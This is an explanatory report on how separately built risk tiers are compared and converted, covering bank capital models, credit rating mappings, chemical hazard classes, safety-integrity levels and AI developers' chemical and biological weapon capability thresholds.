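A bank must hold capital, which is money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans after each is multiplied by a risk weight. Under rules from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, large banks can use their own models to estimate the inputs to these weights. The main inputs are the probability that a borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose (loss given default). A formula in the rules turns them into a risk weight. Lower estimates let a bank hold less capital, so banks have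 a motive to keep them low.

In June 2012, average risk weights for credit ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks. The differences could have arisen because some banks held safer loans or used more optimistic models. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes two ways of separating these explanations.

The Committee first examined data on the actual portfolios of more than 100 banks and found that differences in what the banks owned could explain up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights. Even under the older Basel I rules, which fixed one weight for each broad class of asset and did not use models, the average weights of the same 67 banks would still have ranged from 22% to 64%.

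To study the rest of the variation, the Committee sent 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers, made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it had an exposure, so these were estimates it actually used. For most of the list, the Committee told the banks to assume an ordinary unsecured loan, whatever they had actually lent, so that collateral could not explain the differences. Because the borrower, the type of loan and the date were all fixed, the remaining disagreement had to come from the practices of the banks and their national regulators.

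The banks mostly agreed on which of two borrowers was more likely to default, but not on how large the risk was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Risk weights are proportional to this estimate, so if two banks agree on the probability of default but one expects to lose 45% of the loan if the borrower defaults and the other 15%, the first must hold three times as much capital against it.

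Two organisations can rank cases in the same order and use the same cut point, yet still put the same case in different tiers. Suppose two banks rank their borrowers identically, but one bank's estimated default probabilities are always twice the other's. If both use "High" for any probability above 1%, a borrower that one bank puts at 0.8% and the other at 1.6% will be High only at the second bank.

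The Committee also estimated how much these differences affect a bank's overall capital ratio. It assumed that every bank started with capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then recalculated the ratio using the median risk weight for each borrower. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by less than one percentage point. The largest fall was 2.2 points, to 7.8%, and the largest rise was 1.8 points. The bank with the largest fall would have had about 28% more risk-weighted assets if it had used the median weights.

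Of the ten banks more than one point from the benchmark, eight were more cautious than the median and only two had unusually low risk weights. A desire to save capital therefore can't explain most of the large deviations.

These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that each bank lent the same amount to every borrower on the list, and that the listed borrowers were typical of its loans to governments, banks and companies. The list covered about 44% of the average bank's exposure to governments but less than 10% of its exposure to companies. It also consisted mainly of borrowers that rarely default, for which banks have little data on losses.

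Because the Committee collected the banks' estimates as well as their final risk weights, it could look for the source of their disagreement. When it replaced every bank's loss given default with the median, the spread in risk weights for governments fell by about 70%. When it did the same with the probability of default, the spread fell by about half. Supervisors also visited 12 of the banks and found more specific causes. For example, several of the outliers had applied data from medium-sized businesses to very large companies. The Committee could not know the true risk, though, so being an outlier did not show that a bank was wrong.

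### The spread since 2013

The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, now runs such comparisons every year. EBA (2026) reports the 2025 results for credit risk, based on data from the end of 2024. Since 2015, banks' estimates of the probability of default have moved closer together for several kinds of loan, including company loans and mortgages. For company loans, the range containing nearly all banks' estimates shrank from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points, although the range for the middle half hardly changed. Estimates of loss given default showed no clear trend.

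The EBA suggests that regulators' efforts to standardise the estimates may have contributed to the narrower spread. But this comparison uses each bank's average over its own loans, not a shared list of borrowers, so the banks' loans may instead have become more alike. To check how far real differences in risk explain the spread, the EBA grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with more past defaults tended to estimate higher probabilities of default, but the groups overlapped widely, and the EBA concluded that past defaults alone did not appear to justify the spread.

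National supervisors also reviewed the banks' estimates and considered almost half of them adequate. In several portfolios, they found that 10–13% of estimates were too low without good reason, while the share that was too high rarely exceeded 5%. These errors tended to reduce the capital banks had to hold, unlike the large deviations in 2013.

The same EBA report contains evidence that stricter common rules reduce disagreement. Banks estimate default and loss twice, once for capital requirements and once for their accounts, and the accounting rules leave more room for judgement. The table compares the spread within each set of estimates, as a percentage of the average estimate, for banks that model both default and loss themselves.

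| Estimate | Spread in capital estimates | Spread in accounting estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default, companies | 40% | 74% |
| Probability of default, mortgages | 63% | 73% |
| Loss given default, companies | 32% | 49% |
| Loss given default, mortgages | 38% | 112% |

Better agreement between modellers explains only part of this difference. Regulators also impose minimum values on the capital estimates, which reduces the variation among the lowest ones. For mortgages, no bank could use an average loss given default below 10%, and the accounting figures indicate that many banks would otherwise have gone lower. Accounting estimates are also supposed to respond more to the state of the economy.

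Tighter rules take a long time to work. The EBA set out its programme to repair banks' models in 2016 and expected most of the changes to be complete by January 2022. Four years after that date, some portfolios still did not comply.

### The output floor

In 2013 the Basel Committee considered several responses to the differences it had found, including more disclosure, clearer guidance and limits on the estimates. In December 2017 it also agreed on an output floor, which sets a minimum for the final result. Each bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with standard weights set by regulators. It must then use the higher of the model result and 72.5% of the standard result.

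Suppose three banks own identical loans, and the standard weights give each of them risk-weighted assets of 100 million dollars. Their models give 50, 70 and 90 million. Without the floor, the most cautious bank needs 1.8 times as much capital as the most optimistic one. The floor raises the two lower figures to 72.5 million, which reduces the ratio to about 1.24.

The floor reduces the difference without anyone having to decide which model is right. This is also its main weakness. If the bank with the lowest estimate really had safer loans, perhaps because it knew its customers better, the floor would hide that difference. The floor also doesn't correct estimates that are too high. Regulators accept some loss of information in exchange for limiting how much a bank can gain from a model that underestimates risk.

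The output floor is an example of a common floor, a minimum that every organisation applies, though each can be stricter. It works because regulators already had a standard calculation that they could apply to every bank. AI developers have no such calculation for a model's risk, so they would have to agree on one before a regulator could set a minimum at a percentage of its result.

The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030, so it is too early to judge the effects there. Most of the EBA's latest credit data predate the floor. Even when it applies in full, the floor will limit how much capital banks can save, but it won't make them agree about any particular borrower.

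### Common test cases as a method

These experiments found disagreement that nobody could have measured by reading the definitions. The readers had the same phrases, the analysts had the same formula, and the banks had both a formula and supervisors who checked their models. Researchers could measure the remaining variation, and regulators could work on reducing it, because many raters had judged the same cases.

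The Basel exercise is a good model for organisations that want to compare their tiers. The organiser chooses cases that several organisations know well and fixes the details that could otherwise explain a difference. It collects the underlying estimates as well as the tiers, and follows up with the outliers. The CVSS study suggests also repeating some cases after a few months. Without repeats, the organiser could mistake one assessor's inconsistency for a lasting difference between two organisations.

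AI developers could judge the same case by rating the same model or the same written account of a model's test results. Rating a written account is cheaper and doesn't require companies to share access to their models, but it shows only how they interpret results. Two companies might agree on the tier for a written account and still disagree about the real model because they would have tested it differently.

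Test cases can also become too familiar. The EBA gives banks hypothetical portfolios to value in its market risk exercises, including the one reported in *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026). According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the banks' results moved closer together in the 2024 exercise, partly because the instructions were better and partly because the banks knew the portfolio. Better instructions should also help with new cases, but knowledge of one portfolio may not. An organiser can keep some cases the same to measure a trend and replace others to check that any improvement isn't just due to familiarity.

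Raters can also agree and still be wrong. The Basel Committee warned that benchmarks could reduce variation but lead to a general fall in risk-weighted assets. Banks that learn they are more cautious than the median have a reason to lower their risk estimates towards it. The Committee also saw some value in diverse methods, because banks that all use the same ones may react in the same way and make the financial system less stable.

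For ordinary loans, supervisors can eventually compare banks' estimates with actual defaults, and the EBA found that the estimates were on average higher than the default rates of the previous ten years. Without such a record, if AI developers all moved towards the median rating of a test case, nobody could tell from their agreement whether the median was too low.

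## How other fields convert separately built scales

EU regulators can convert between credit rating agencies' independently built scales because borrowers default often enough to make this possible. The regulators use a mapping, which is a table or rule that matches tiers of one scheme to tiers of another. Regulators and engineers have also tried to connect or replace separate scales for toxic chemicals, safety-critical electronics and cybersecurity risks, with mixed results.

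### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. EU banks that don't use their own models can use these ratings to find the standard risk weight for a loan. But the agencies use different scales. Fitch's runs from AAA to D, while that of France's central bank, the Banque de France, runs from 3++ to P. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799* (2016) converts them all to six common "credit quality steps".

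The conversion relies on the share of companies with a given grade that default within three years. For each step, the table shows the benchmark default rate and the grades from three agencies' scales that fell in that step after a 2019 amendment. Cerved is an Italian agency.

| Step | Benchmark default rate | Permitted range | Fitch | Cerved | Banque de France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0–0.16% | AAA, AA | A1.1, A1.2, A1.3 | 3++ |
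| 2 | 0.25% | 0.17–0.54% | A | A2.1, A2.2, A3.1 | 3+, 3 |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.55–2.39% | BBB | B1.1, B1.2 | 4+ |
| 4 | 7.50% | 2.40–10.99% | BB | B2.1, B2.2 | 4, 5+ |
| 5 | 20.00% | 11.00–26.49% | B | C1.1 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 34.00% | 26.50–100% | CCC and below | C1.2, C2.1 | 7, 8, 9, P |

Suppose a new agency has a grade called "Good", which 400 companies hold on January 1. Three years later, 5 of them have defaulted and 30 have given up their ratings without defaulting. Regulators count each of those 30 as half a company, so the default rate is 5 out of 385, or 1.3%. They repeat the calculation for the companies that hold the grade on each January 1 and July 1, and average at least 20 of these results, giving more weight to the larger groups. The period covered has to include a recession. If the average is 1.1%, "Good" falls within the range for step 3, alongside Fitch's BBB.

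Regulators also check whether the agency means the same thing by "default". The regulation counts distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept less than the borrower promised them, as defaults. An agency that ignored these would report a lower default rate for the same companies, so regulators would adjust its figure before mapping the grade. They also compare the agency's description of the grade with a reference description for each step. These descriptions would be too vague to be much use without the default rates, since step 3 means "moderate" credit risk and step 4 means "substantial".

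Readers who compared only the labels would make mistakes that the table helps them avoid. It places a "B" on the financial strength scale of AM Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, in step 4, but Fitch's "B" in step 5. The benchmark default rate is 7.5% for step 4 and 20% for step 5. Default rates can still differ within a step, by a factor of more than four in step 4.

The mapping needs regular maintenance. The first version covered 26 agencies (EBA, 2023), and a 2018 amendment added five and removed one that was no longer registered. The regulation also sets warning levels for recent default rates, so that regulators can notice if an agency's standards slip. For step 3, the first warning level is 2.4% and the second is 3%.

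The method works less well for agencies that have seen few defaults. Regulators need roughly enough companies in each group to expect one default at the benchmark rate, which is about 100 companies for step 3 and 1,000 for step 1, where defaults are much rarer. They also need at least ten of the half-yearly results. If an agency has too little data, regulators start from its own estimate of the long-run default rate and supplement it with whatever defaults the agency has recorded.

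A short record often can't show whether such an estimate is right. Suppose an agency has given its top grade to 30 companies and none has defaulted in three years. If the true three-year default rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no defaults is 97%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is still 74%. This record therefore barely distinguishes step 1 from step 3, and the mapping depends mainly on the agency's opinion of its grade.

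Even a long record contains less evidence than it appears to, because the groups overlap. A new group starts every six months and runs for three years, so a company that keeps its grade until it defaults can count as a default in six of them. Default rates under the regulation also come only from ratings of companies. For an agency's other scales, such as one for short-term debt, regulators can rely on the agency's own account of how those scales relate to its main one.

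### Toxic chemicals

Toxicologists often measure how poisonous a chemical is by its LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals in a test. A lower figure means a more poisonous chemical. *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a chemical with an oral LD50 of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In 2006, the EU classified it as "harmful" and India classified it as "non-toxic", only because the two governments had set different cut points.

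Rules for labelling chemicals differed even within countries. Four US agencies each had their own, according to *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System* by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Some multinational companies estimated that their products were subject to more than 100 sets of rules worldwide.

Governments, companies and unions spent over a decade on a common scheme, the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023). It has five categories for chemicals that are poisonous to swallow. CSUDH's *GHS HAZCOM Chemical Hygiene Pocket Guide*, from a California university, lists their upper LD50 limits as 5 mg/kg for Category 1, 50 for Category 2, 300 for Category 3, 2,000 for Category 4 and 5,000 for Category 5. The chemical with an LD50 of 257 is therefore in Category 3. According to *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS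 toxicity annotations*, a toxicology paper, Categories 1 to 3 require a "toxic" label and Category 4 a "harmful" one. The common scheme therefore treats this chemical more strictly than the EU or India had.

The GHS replaces the old tiers, whereas the credit rules keep each agency's grades and translate them. Replacement was relatively easy because governments had test results as well as labels, so they could apply the new cut points to existing results without testing more animals. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, recommends this approach. If India had kept only a list of "non-toxic" chemicals, someone would have had to test them all again.

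A UN committee of experts maintains the GHS, but each country decides whether to adopt it and which parts, known as building blocks, to use. A country can leave out a type of hazard, or just the milder categories within one. If it covers a type of hazard, it must include the most severe category, and it can't skip a category in the middle. For example, the EU adopted Categories 1 to 4 for acute toxicity but left out Category 5. A chemical with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg therefore counts as acutely toxic in a country that uses all five categories, but not in the EU.

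Two countries that follow the rule and have the same test result can disagree about whether a mild hazard needs a label, but they can't put a severe hazard in different categories. A reader who knows which blocks each country has adopted can also tell whether a chemical has no label because it is safe or because the country doesn't use that category.

Common cut points still don't guarantee the same classification, because governments may use different test results. Japan put the industrial chemical dicyclopentadiene in Category 4, using LD50 figures of 346.5 to 590 from rats, according to ChemADVISOR, a regulatory information company. New Zealand put it in Category 3 because it used a result from mice. Both governments applied the cut points correctly, but to reach the same category they would also have needed a rule about which animals or studies take priority.

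Governments can also consider different amounts of evidence. For the fungicide captafol, Ta and colleagues found two health hazard classifications in the EU and eight in Japan, partly because Japan consulted sources that reported more kinds of harm. The rules for mixtures have differed too. The EU normally took a highly toxic ingredient into account if it made up at least 0.1% of a mixture, while the UN's text set the threshold at 1%.

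Countries also update their rules at different speeds. US workplace rules mainly follow the seventh revision of the GHS, according to OSHA's *Hazard communication* (2026), although the UN has since reached the eleventh, set out in PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary*. UNITAR cites a UN assessment that the GHS was not operational in more than 120 countries, and governments have set a 2030 target for all of them to adopt it.

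Governments could agree on the GHS partly because it classifies hazard, meaning what a chemical can do to someone who is exposed to it, and hazard can be measured in a laboratory. Each country still decides how to assess risk, which is harder to standardise and also depends on how much exposure there is. A sealed drum and an open bucket of the same chemical therefore get the same category, even though the open bucket may expose people to more of it.

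### Safety-critical electronics

People's safety depends on some electronic systems, such as the pressure cut-off in a refinery or the brake controls in a car. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for these systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, which adapts that standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. The two sets of levels do not match in order (A with 1, B with 2 and so on).

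IEC 61508 defines its safety integrity levels (SILs) by the probability of a dangerous failure. A system that operates continuously at SIL 3 must have between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For a system that acts only in rare emergencies, the standard instead uses the probability that the system fails when needed, which is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ at SIL 3.

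Engineers can convert between these two measures if they know how often emergencies happen. Suppose a refinery's cut-off fails once in 1,000 emergencies, the upper limit for SIL 3, and there is one emergency a year. It will fail about once in 1,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is close to the upper limit for a continuous system at SIL 3.

Engineers instead set the automotive levels by adding three ratings, as Krisper explains. They rate how badly a fault could injure people (1 to 3), how often drivers are in a situation where it would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for them to keep control (1 to 3). A total of 10, the maximum, gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

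Suppose a fault could kill someone, would matter on almost every drive and would leave most drivers unable to keep control. It gets the maximum ratings of 3, 4 and 3, so the system that has to prevent it needs level D. If nearly every driver could easily keep control, the last rating would fall to 1 and the system would need only level B. This change reflects a judgement about drivers, while the electronics fail just as often as before.

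ISO 26262 suggests limits for random hardware failures, but these don't reliably map its levels onto SILs. The limit is 10⁻⁷ an hour for both B and C, and 10⁻⁸ for D. Matching the levels by these figures would put B and C at SIL 3 and D at SIL 4. In practice, engineers often treat D as roughly equivalent to SIL 3 and regard SIL 4 as having no automotive counterpart. The figures don't settle the matter partly because much of each standard covers how engineers design, test and review a system. These requirements are meant to prevent design mistakes and software bugs, which don't occur at a random rate that engineers could look up.

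Even two automotive ratings may not be comparable. Krisper notes that engineers can rate exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by the share of driving time it takes up, and that switching between the two can completely change the rating. For example, a commuter might cross a railway line on most drives but take only a few seconds each time.

Separate committees maintain the two standards, and neither includes a conversion table. A company that wants to sell the same chip to carmakers and factories can assess it under both. This takes more work than looking up an equivalent level, but it avoids claiming that the levels match when they don't.

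### Units within one organisation

Conversion might be easiest inside a single organisation, where leaders can tell everyone which scale to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives guidance on this in its IR 8286 series on cybersecurity risk registers, which are lists of risks with details such as their likelihood, impact, owner and planned response. Leaders decide how much risk the organisation will accept, and units turn this into specific limits for their own systems. The units then send their registers upwards to staff, who restate the entries in consistent terms and categories (called "normalising") before combining them.

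Suppose a company's payments unit reports a 10% annual chance of losing $2 million, while its warehouse unit reports only a "High" risk. The central team can enter an expected loss of $200,000 for payments, but it has to ask the warehouse unit for an estimate.

The shared quantity is usually money, though NIST's guidance also allows ratings on a common scale. The organisation has to maintain the criteria itself, because no outside body checks that different units' estimates mean the same thing. Its main advantage over a regulator is that it can require any unit to revise an entry or explain the reasoning behind it.

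Normalising the registers loses some information. As with a shared risk matrix, a risk that a small subsidiary rightly rates High may become Low in the combined register. If ten units list stolen passwords as a risk, and nine have good protection but one has almost none, the central team may hide that difference by merging the entries. If a unit estimates a loss of between 1 and 20 million, the board may see only a single figure. The units should therefore keep their original registers and use them for their own decisions.

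Combining the registers can also reveal a shared dependence that the ratings alone would not show. For example, five units might each list an outage at the same cloud supplier.

Normalising the registers doesn't make the estimates in them accurate. A company may see enough minor fraud to check its estimates every year, but it can't do the same for a once-in-a-century attack that shuts down the whole business.

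### Conditions for a reliable conversion

| Scheme | What makes conversion possible | Who maintains it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit quality steps | Observed default rates | EU regulators | Grades with few companies or defaults |
| GHS | Laboratory measurements and agreed criteria | A UN committee, with national regulators | Different test data, optional categories, different revisions |
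| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Only a partial overlap in hardware failure rates | Separate standards committees | Levels that include different judgements |
| NIST IR 8286 | Estimated losses or a common rating scale | The organisation itself | Rare losses and details lost in combining entries |

Conversion is most reliable where outcomes are frequent or a laboratory can measure what the scales describe. Regulators can then use default records for an agency's ratings, or a chemical's test results, to correct a bad mapping. Conversion is least reliable where the tiers encode different judgements, as in the two engineering standards, or where the harm is too rare to check anyone's estimate. A shared unit is not enough in these cases. Two companies can both express the risk of a once-in-a-century disaster in dollars and still be unable to find out whose estimate is more accurate.

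This suggests that AI developers' tiers can't be converted by observing how often each tier leads to a catastrophe. Suppose 20 advanced models are in use at any time for ten years, a total of 200 model-years, and no catastrophe occurs. If each model had a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record would be 82%. At an annual risk of 0.01% it would be 98%, and at 1% it would be 13%. The record would therefore be some evidence against a risk as high as 1%, but it would barely help distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Waiting for enough catastrophes to distinguish them would defeat the purpose of the tiers, which is to help prevent catastrophes.

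The credit method is more likely to work for smaller harms. If investigators could reliably attribute ordinary fraud or cyberattacks to particular models, they could compare the rates of these harms across developers' tiers. These rates might not predict the worst harms well, though, since a model that helps many people commit petty fraud won't necessarily help anyone build a biological weapon.

The approach used for chemicals looks more promising for capability thresholds, since chemical hazard classes also describe what something can do. Developers could run the same tests on their models, publish the scores and agree on common cut points. Each could keep extra tiers at the milder end, as countries do with the GHS building blocks. This would show whether two models were equally capable on those tests, but equally capable models could still differ in how dangerous they are.

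The comparison with chemicals has limits. A chemical's toxicity stays the same after it goes on sale, while users can make an AI model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time. The choice of test setup could therefore cause the same kind of disagreement as the choice between rats and mice, and developers would have to revisit that choice more often. AI test results are also harder to interpret than counts of dead animals, because it is much less clear which scores, if any, correspond to a real ability to carry out an attack.

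The comparison with credit ratings has a different weakness. Rating agencies assess thousands of other companies, whereas AI developers mostly assess a few models of their own. Even if outsiders could observe the outcomes, each tier would contain very few cases.

Until developers share a test or a reliable estimate of harm, assessing one chip under two standards may be the most useful precedent. An outside evaluator could similarly classify the same model under two developers' frameworks. This would show how the two frameworks' tiers compare for that model, without assuming that "High" in one has a fixed equivalent in the other. The evaluator would need access to the model and definitions clear enough for an outsider to apply.

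## What AI developers' tiers say when read side by side

An evaluator who wanted to classify one model under two developers' frameworks would have to start from the published definitions. If they found a case that fits one tier's definition but not the other's, they would know the tiers aren't equivalent. But they couldn't confirm that two tiers are equivalent from the definitions alone, because two companies could apply the same sentence differently, just as security analysts who shared a formula still gave the same flaw different ratings.

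The comparison also depends on which edition of each document is read. Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds are older. They appear in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023.

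OpenAI published two other documents in 2026 that a reader could mistake for the new edition. The Frontier Governance Framework, released in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, released in November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI classified Astra under version 2 in September, so that is the right edition to compare with the other two companies' texts.

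### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. OpenAI's thresholds are High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table uses the wording from version 3.0, dated September 2025.

| Tier | Who gets help | Harm | Baseline | Degree of help | Safeguards |
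|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated | "Significantly help" | Filters, access controls, testing and security (its "ASL-3" protections) |
| OpenAI High | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables the person to succeed | Protection against misuse before release, and stronger security |
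| Google DeepMind CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | None stated | Enough to produce that harm | Security in line with RAND Level 2 (version 3.1 raised this somewhat), and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces the specialist | ASL-3 protections for more uses, and policy proposals for early detection |
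| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no one if the model does the work itself | A highly dangerous novel threat, or full production of a regulated or novel biological one | None stated in the threshold | Enables the expert, or works without human intervention | Protection during development as well as before release |

CB-1 and High look similar, but some cases meet one tier's definition and not the other's. Both tiers concern people with modest training, and both leave out new kinds of weapon. The companies would probably agree about many models, especially very weak and very strong ones.

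Suppose a model can coach a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent but gives no useful help with spreading it. OpenAI's High tier requires only that the person can create the threat, so the model could qualify. Anthropic's CB-1 tier requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" the weapon, so the same model could fall short.

Tiers can also differ in the amount of harm they involve. OpenAI's whole framework concerns severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's CB-1 requires a serious potential for "catastrophic" damage. Anthropic uses that term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it follows the plain meaning rather than any legal definition. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would meet OpenAI's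 definition of severe harm, but two reasonable people at Anthropic could disagree about whether it was catastrophic.

Google DeepMind's level is harder to match with either because it describes the attacker by resources instead of training. A chemistry professor with no money has low resources but is not a novice, while a wealthy person who dropped out of school is a novice but may have more than medium resources. A model that helped only one of these people could reach one company's tier but not the other's.

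Google DeepMind also judges a different quantity. Suppose model A gives each of 1,000 would-be attackers an extra 0.1% chance of killing 10,000 people, while model B gives each of 10 attackers an extra 10% chance. Each model adds 10,000 expected deaths, so both fall on the same side of any threshold for expected harm. But it would be odd to say that a 0.1% chance "enables" someone to make a weapon, so model B is a much better candidate for OpenAI's High.

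Google DeepMind's level resembles a risk threshold, although the company puts no number on "at severe scale". Google DeepMind says it analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities those paths require. This is close to the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that outsiders can't check where the level should be set without knowing how much harm the company had in mind.

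The tiers also cover different hazards. Google DeepMind includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI lists them only as an area where it is still developing threat models and tests, and Anthropic's two thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model that could help a small group build a radiological device, but no other weapon, might reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching any weapons tier at the other two companies.

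### Novel weapons

At the upper end, the detailed thresholds for CB-2 and Critical match less well than those at the lower end. The two tiers appear to correspond because of the split between known and novel weapons. OpenAI's general definitions add to this impression, since High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical ones could introduce unprecedented new routes.

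Anthropic believes that the main barrier to novel weapons is a shortage of experts. A model meets its CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and it must be able to take the weapon from design to use.

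A model can instead reach OpenAI's Critical tier by improving what an expert can do. Suppose a model helps a leading virologist design a pathogen that she couldn't have designed alone, but is useless to anyone with less experience. It could reach Critical because it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, but it wouldn't reach CB-2 because the team would still need the virologist.

OpenAI has a second way to reach Critical, which has no counterpart in CB-2. A model qualifies if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthrax is a regulated agent but not a novel weapon, so a model that made it without human intervention could be Critical at OpenAI but would not meet CB-2. It would reach CB-1 at most, and only if it also helped people with basic training use the anthrax.

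Cases that meet CB-2 but not Critical are harder to find. A model that replaced a top specialist for a team of recent PhDs would probably also count as enabling an expert, if OpenAI regards those PhDs as experts. CB-2 therefore seems to be the narrower tier. If so, a CB-2 rating would be some evidence that OpenAI would rate the model Critical, but a Critical rating would be much weaker evidence that Anthropic would rate it CB-2. This comparison depends on what OpenAI means by "expert".

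The definition of Anthropic's upper tier has also changed. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for CBRN capabilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it changed the threshold for novel weapons again, to "better track the threat model of concern", as Anthropic (2026) put it in its log of updates. The attacker in the definition changed from a state programme to a team with a few million dollars, and the definition no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the new threshold. Reports that one Anthropic model was below the upper threshold in 2025 and another was below it in August 2026 would therefore refer to different thresholds.

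### Where Tracked Capability Levels fit

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had only one critical level for CBRN weapons, so it had no separate tier to compare with CB-2 and Critical. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Google DeepMind already applied some safeguards before a model reached a critical level, and the tracked levels add a named threshold below that level.

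Many comparisons match tiers by position, and Google DeepMind's addition of a tracked level below its critical level shows why this is unreliable. Suppose a reader starts by matching each company's lowest tier. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind's lowest tier is the critical level, so the reader matches it with OpenAI's High. Once a domain has a tracked level, the reader matches that level with High and the critical level with OpenAI's Critical. This change could happen even if the critical level's definition stayed the same and no model became more dangerous.

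Matching tiers from the top down causes the opposite problem. Google DeepMind's critical level pairs with OpenAI's Critical in both versions only because each is the highest tier. But Google DeepMind's definition concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who are closer to the novice in OpenAI's High tier than to the expert in its Critical tier.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new numbered level in its policy in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If thresholds don't form natural groups at one company, there is no reason to expect the groups at two companies to match.

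The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels as one of the update's main improvements, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. An extra tier tells outsiders more about how a company sorts its own models, but doesn't help them check whether the sorting is right.

### How much help is "significant"

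Even if two companies agreed on the attacker, the weapon and the harm, they would still need to agree on how much help from a model is enough to reach a given tier. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, found that frameworks leave the meaning of terms such as "significant" uplift to judgement.

The choice of baseline makes this vagueness worse. In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. 2% succeed with only the tools of 2021, 4% with the best AI models of 2023, and 8% with a new model. The new model quadruples the 2021 success rate, adding 6 percentage points, but only doubles the 2023 rate, adding 4 points. Whether "significant" means at least tripling the success rate or adding at least 5 percentage points, the model crosses the threshold only against the 2021 baseline.

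Ratios and differences can also rank the same increases differently. A model that raises the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten but adds only 9 successes in every 10,000 attempts. One that raises the rate from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 2,000 successes in every 10,000 attempts. Which increase an assessor will worry about depends on whether they think in ratios or numbers of attacks, and none of the three thresholds requires either measure.

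Assuming that OpenAI's 2021 baseline always makes it stricter would not correct for the difference in baselines. OpenAI states its date in the threshold for High, whereas Anthropic gives its date only as an example, in a footnote to CB-2. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 has no date. The obvious reading of CB-1 is that it compares a person with the model to the same person without it, but that leaves open whether the person without it could use another company's model.

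In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be much more cautious than the threshold required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic still says it can't give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

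This defence is reasonable, because a flexible definition lets a company switch to a better test. If a company had promised in 2023 to judge biological risk by a multiple-choice exam, and models later got perfect scores without being much use in a laboratory, the promise would have committed it to a poor test. But with a flexible definition, an outsider can no longer tell whether a model has moved up a tier because it improved or because the company changed the test. Publishing each test alongside the result would reduce this problem while leaving the company free to improve its methods.

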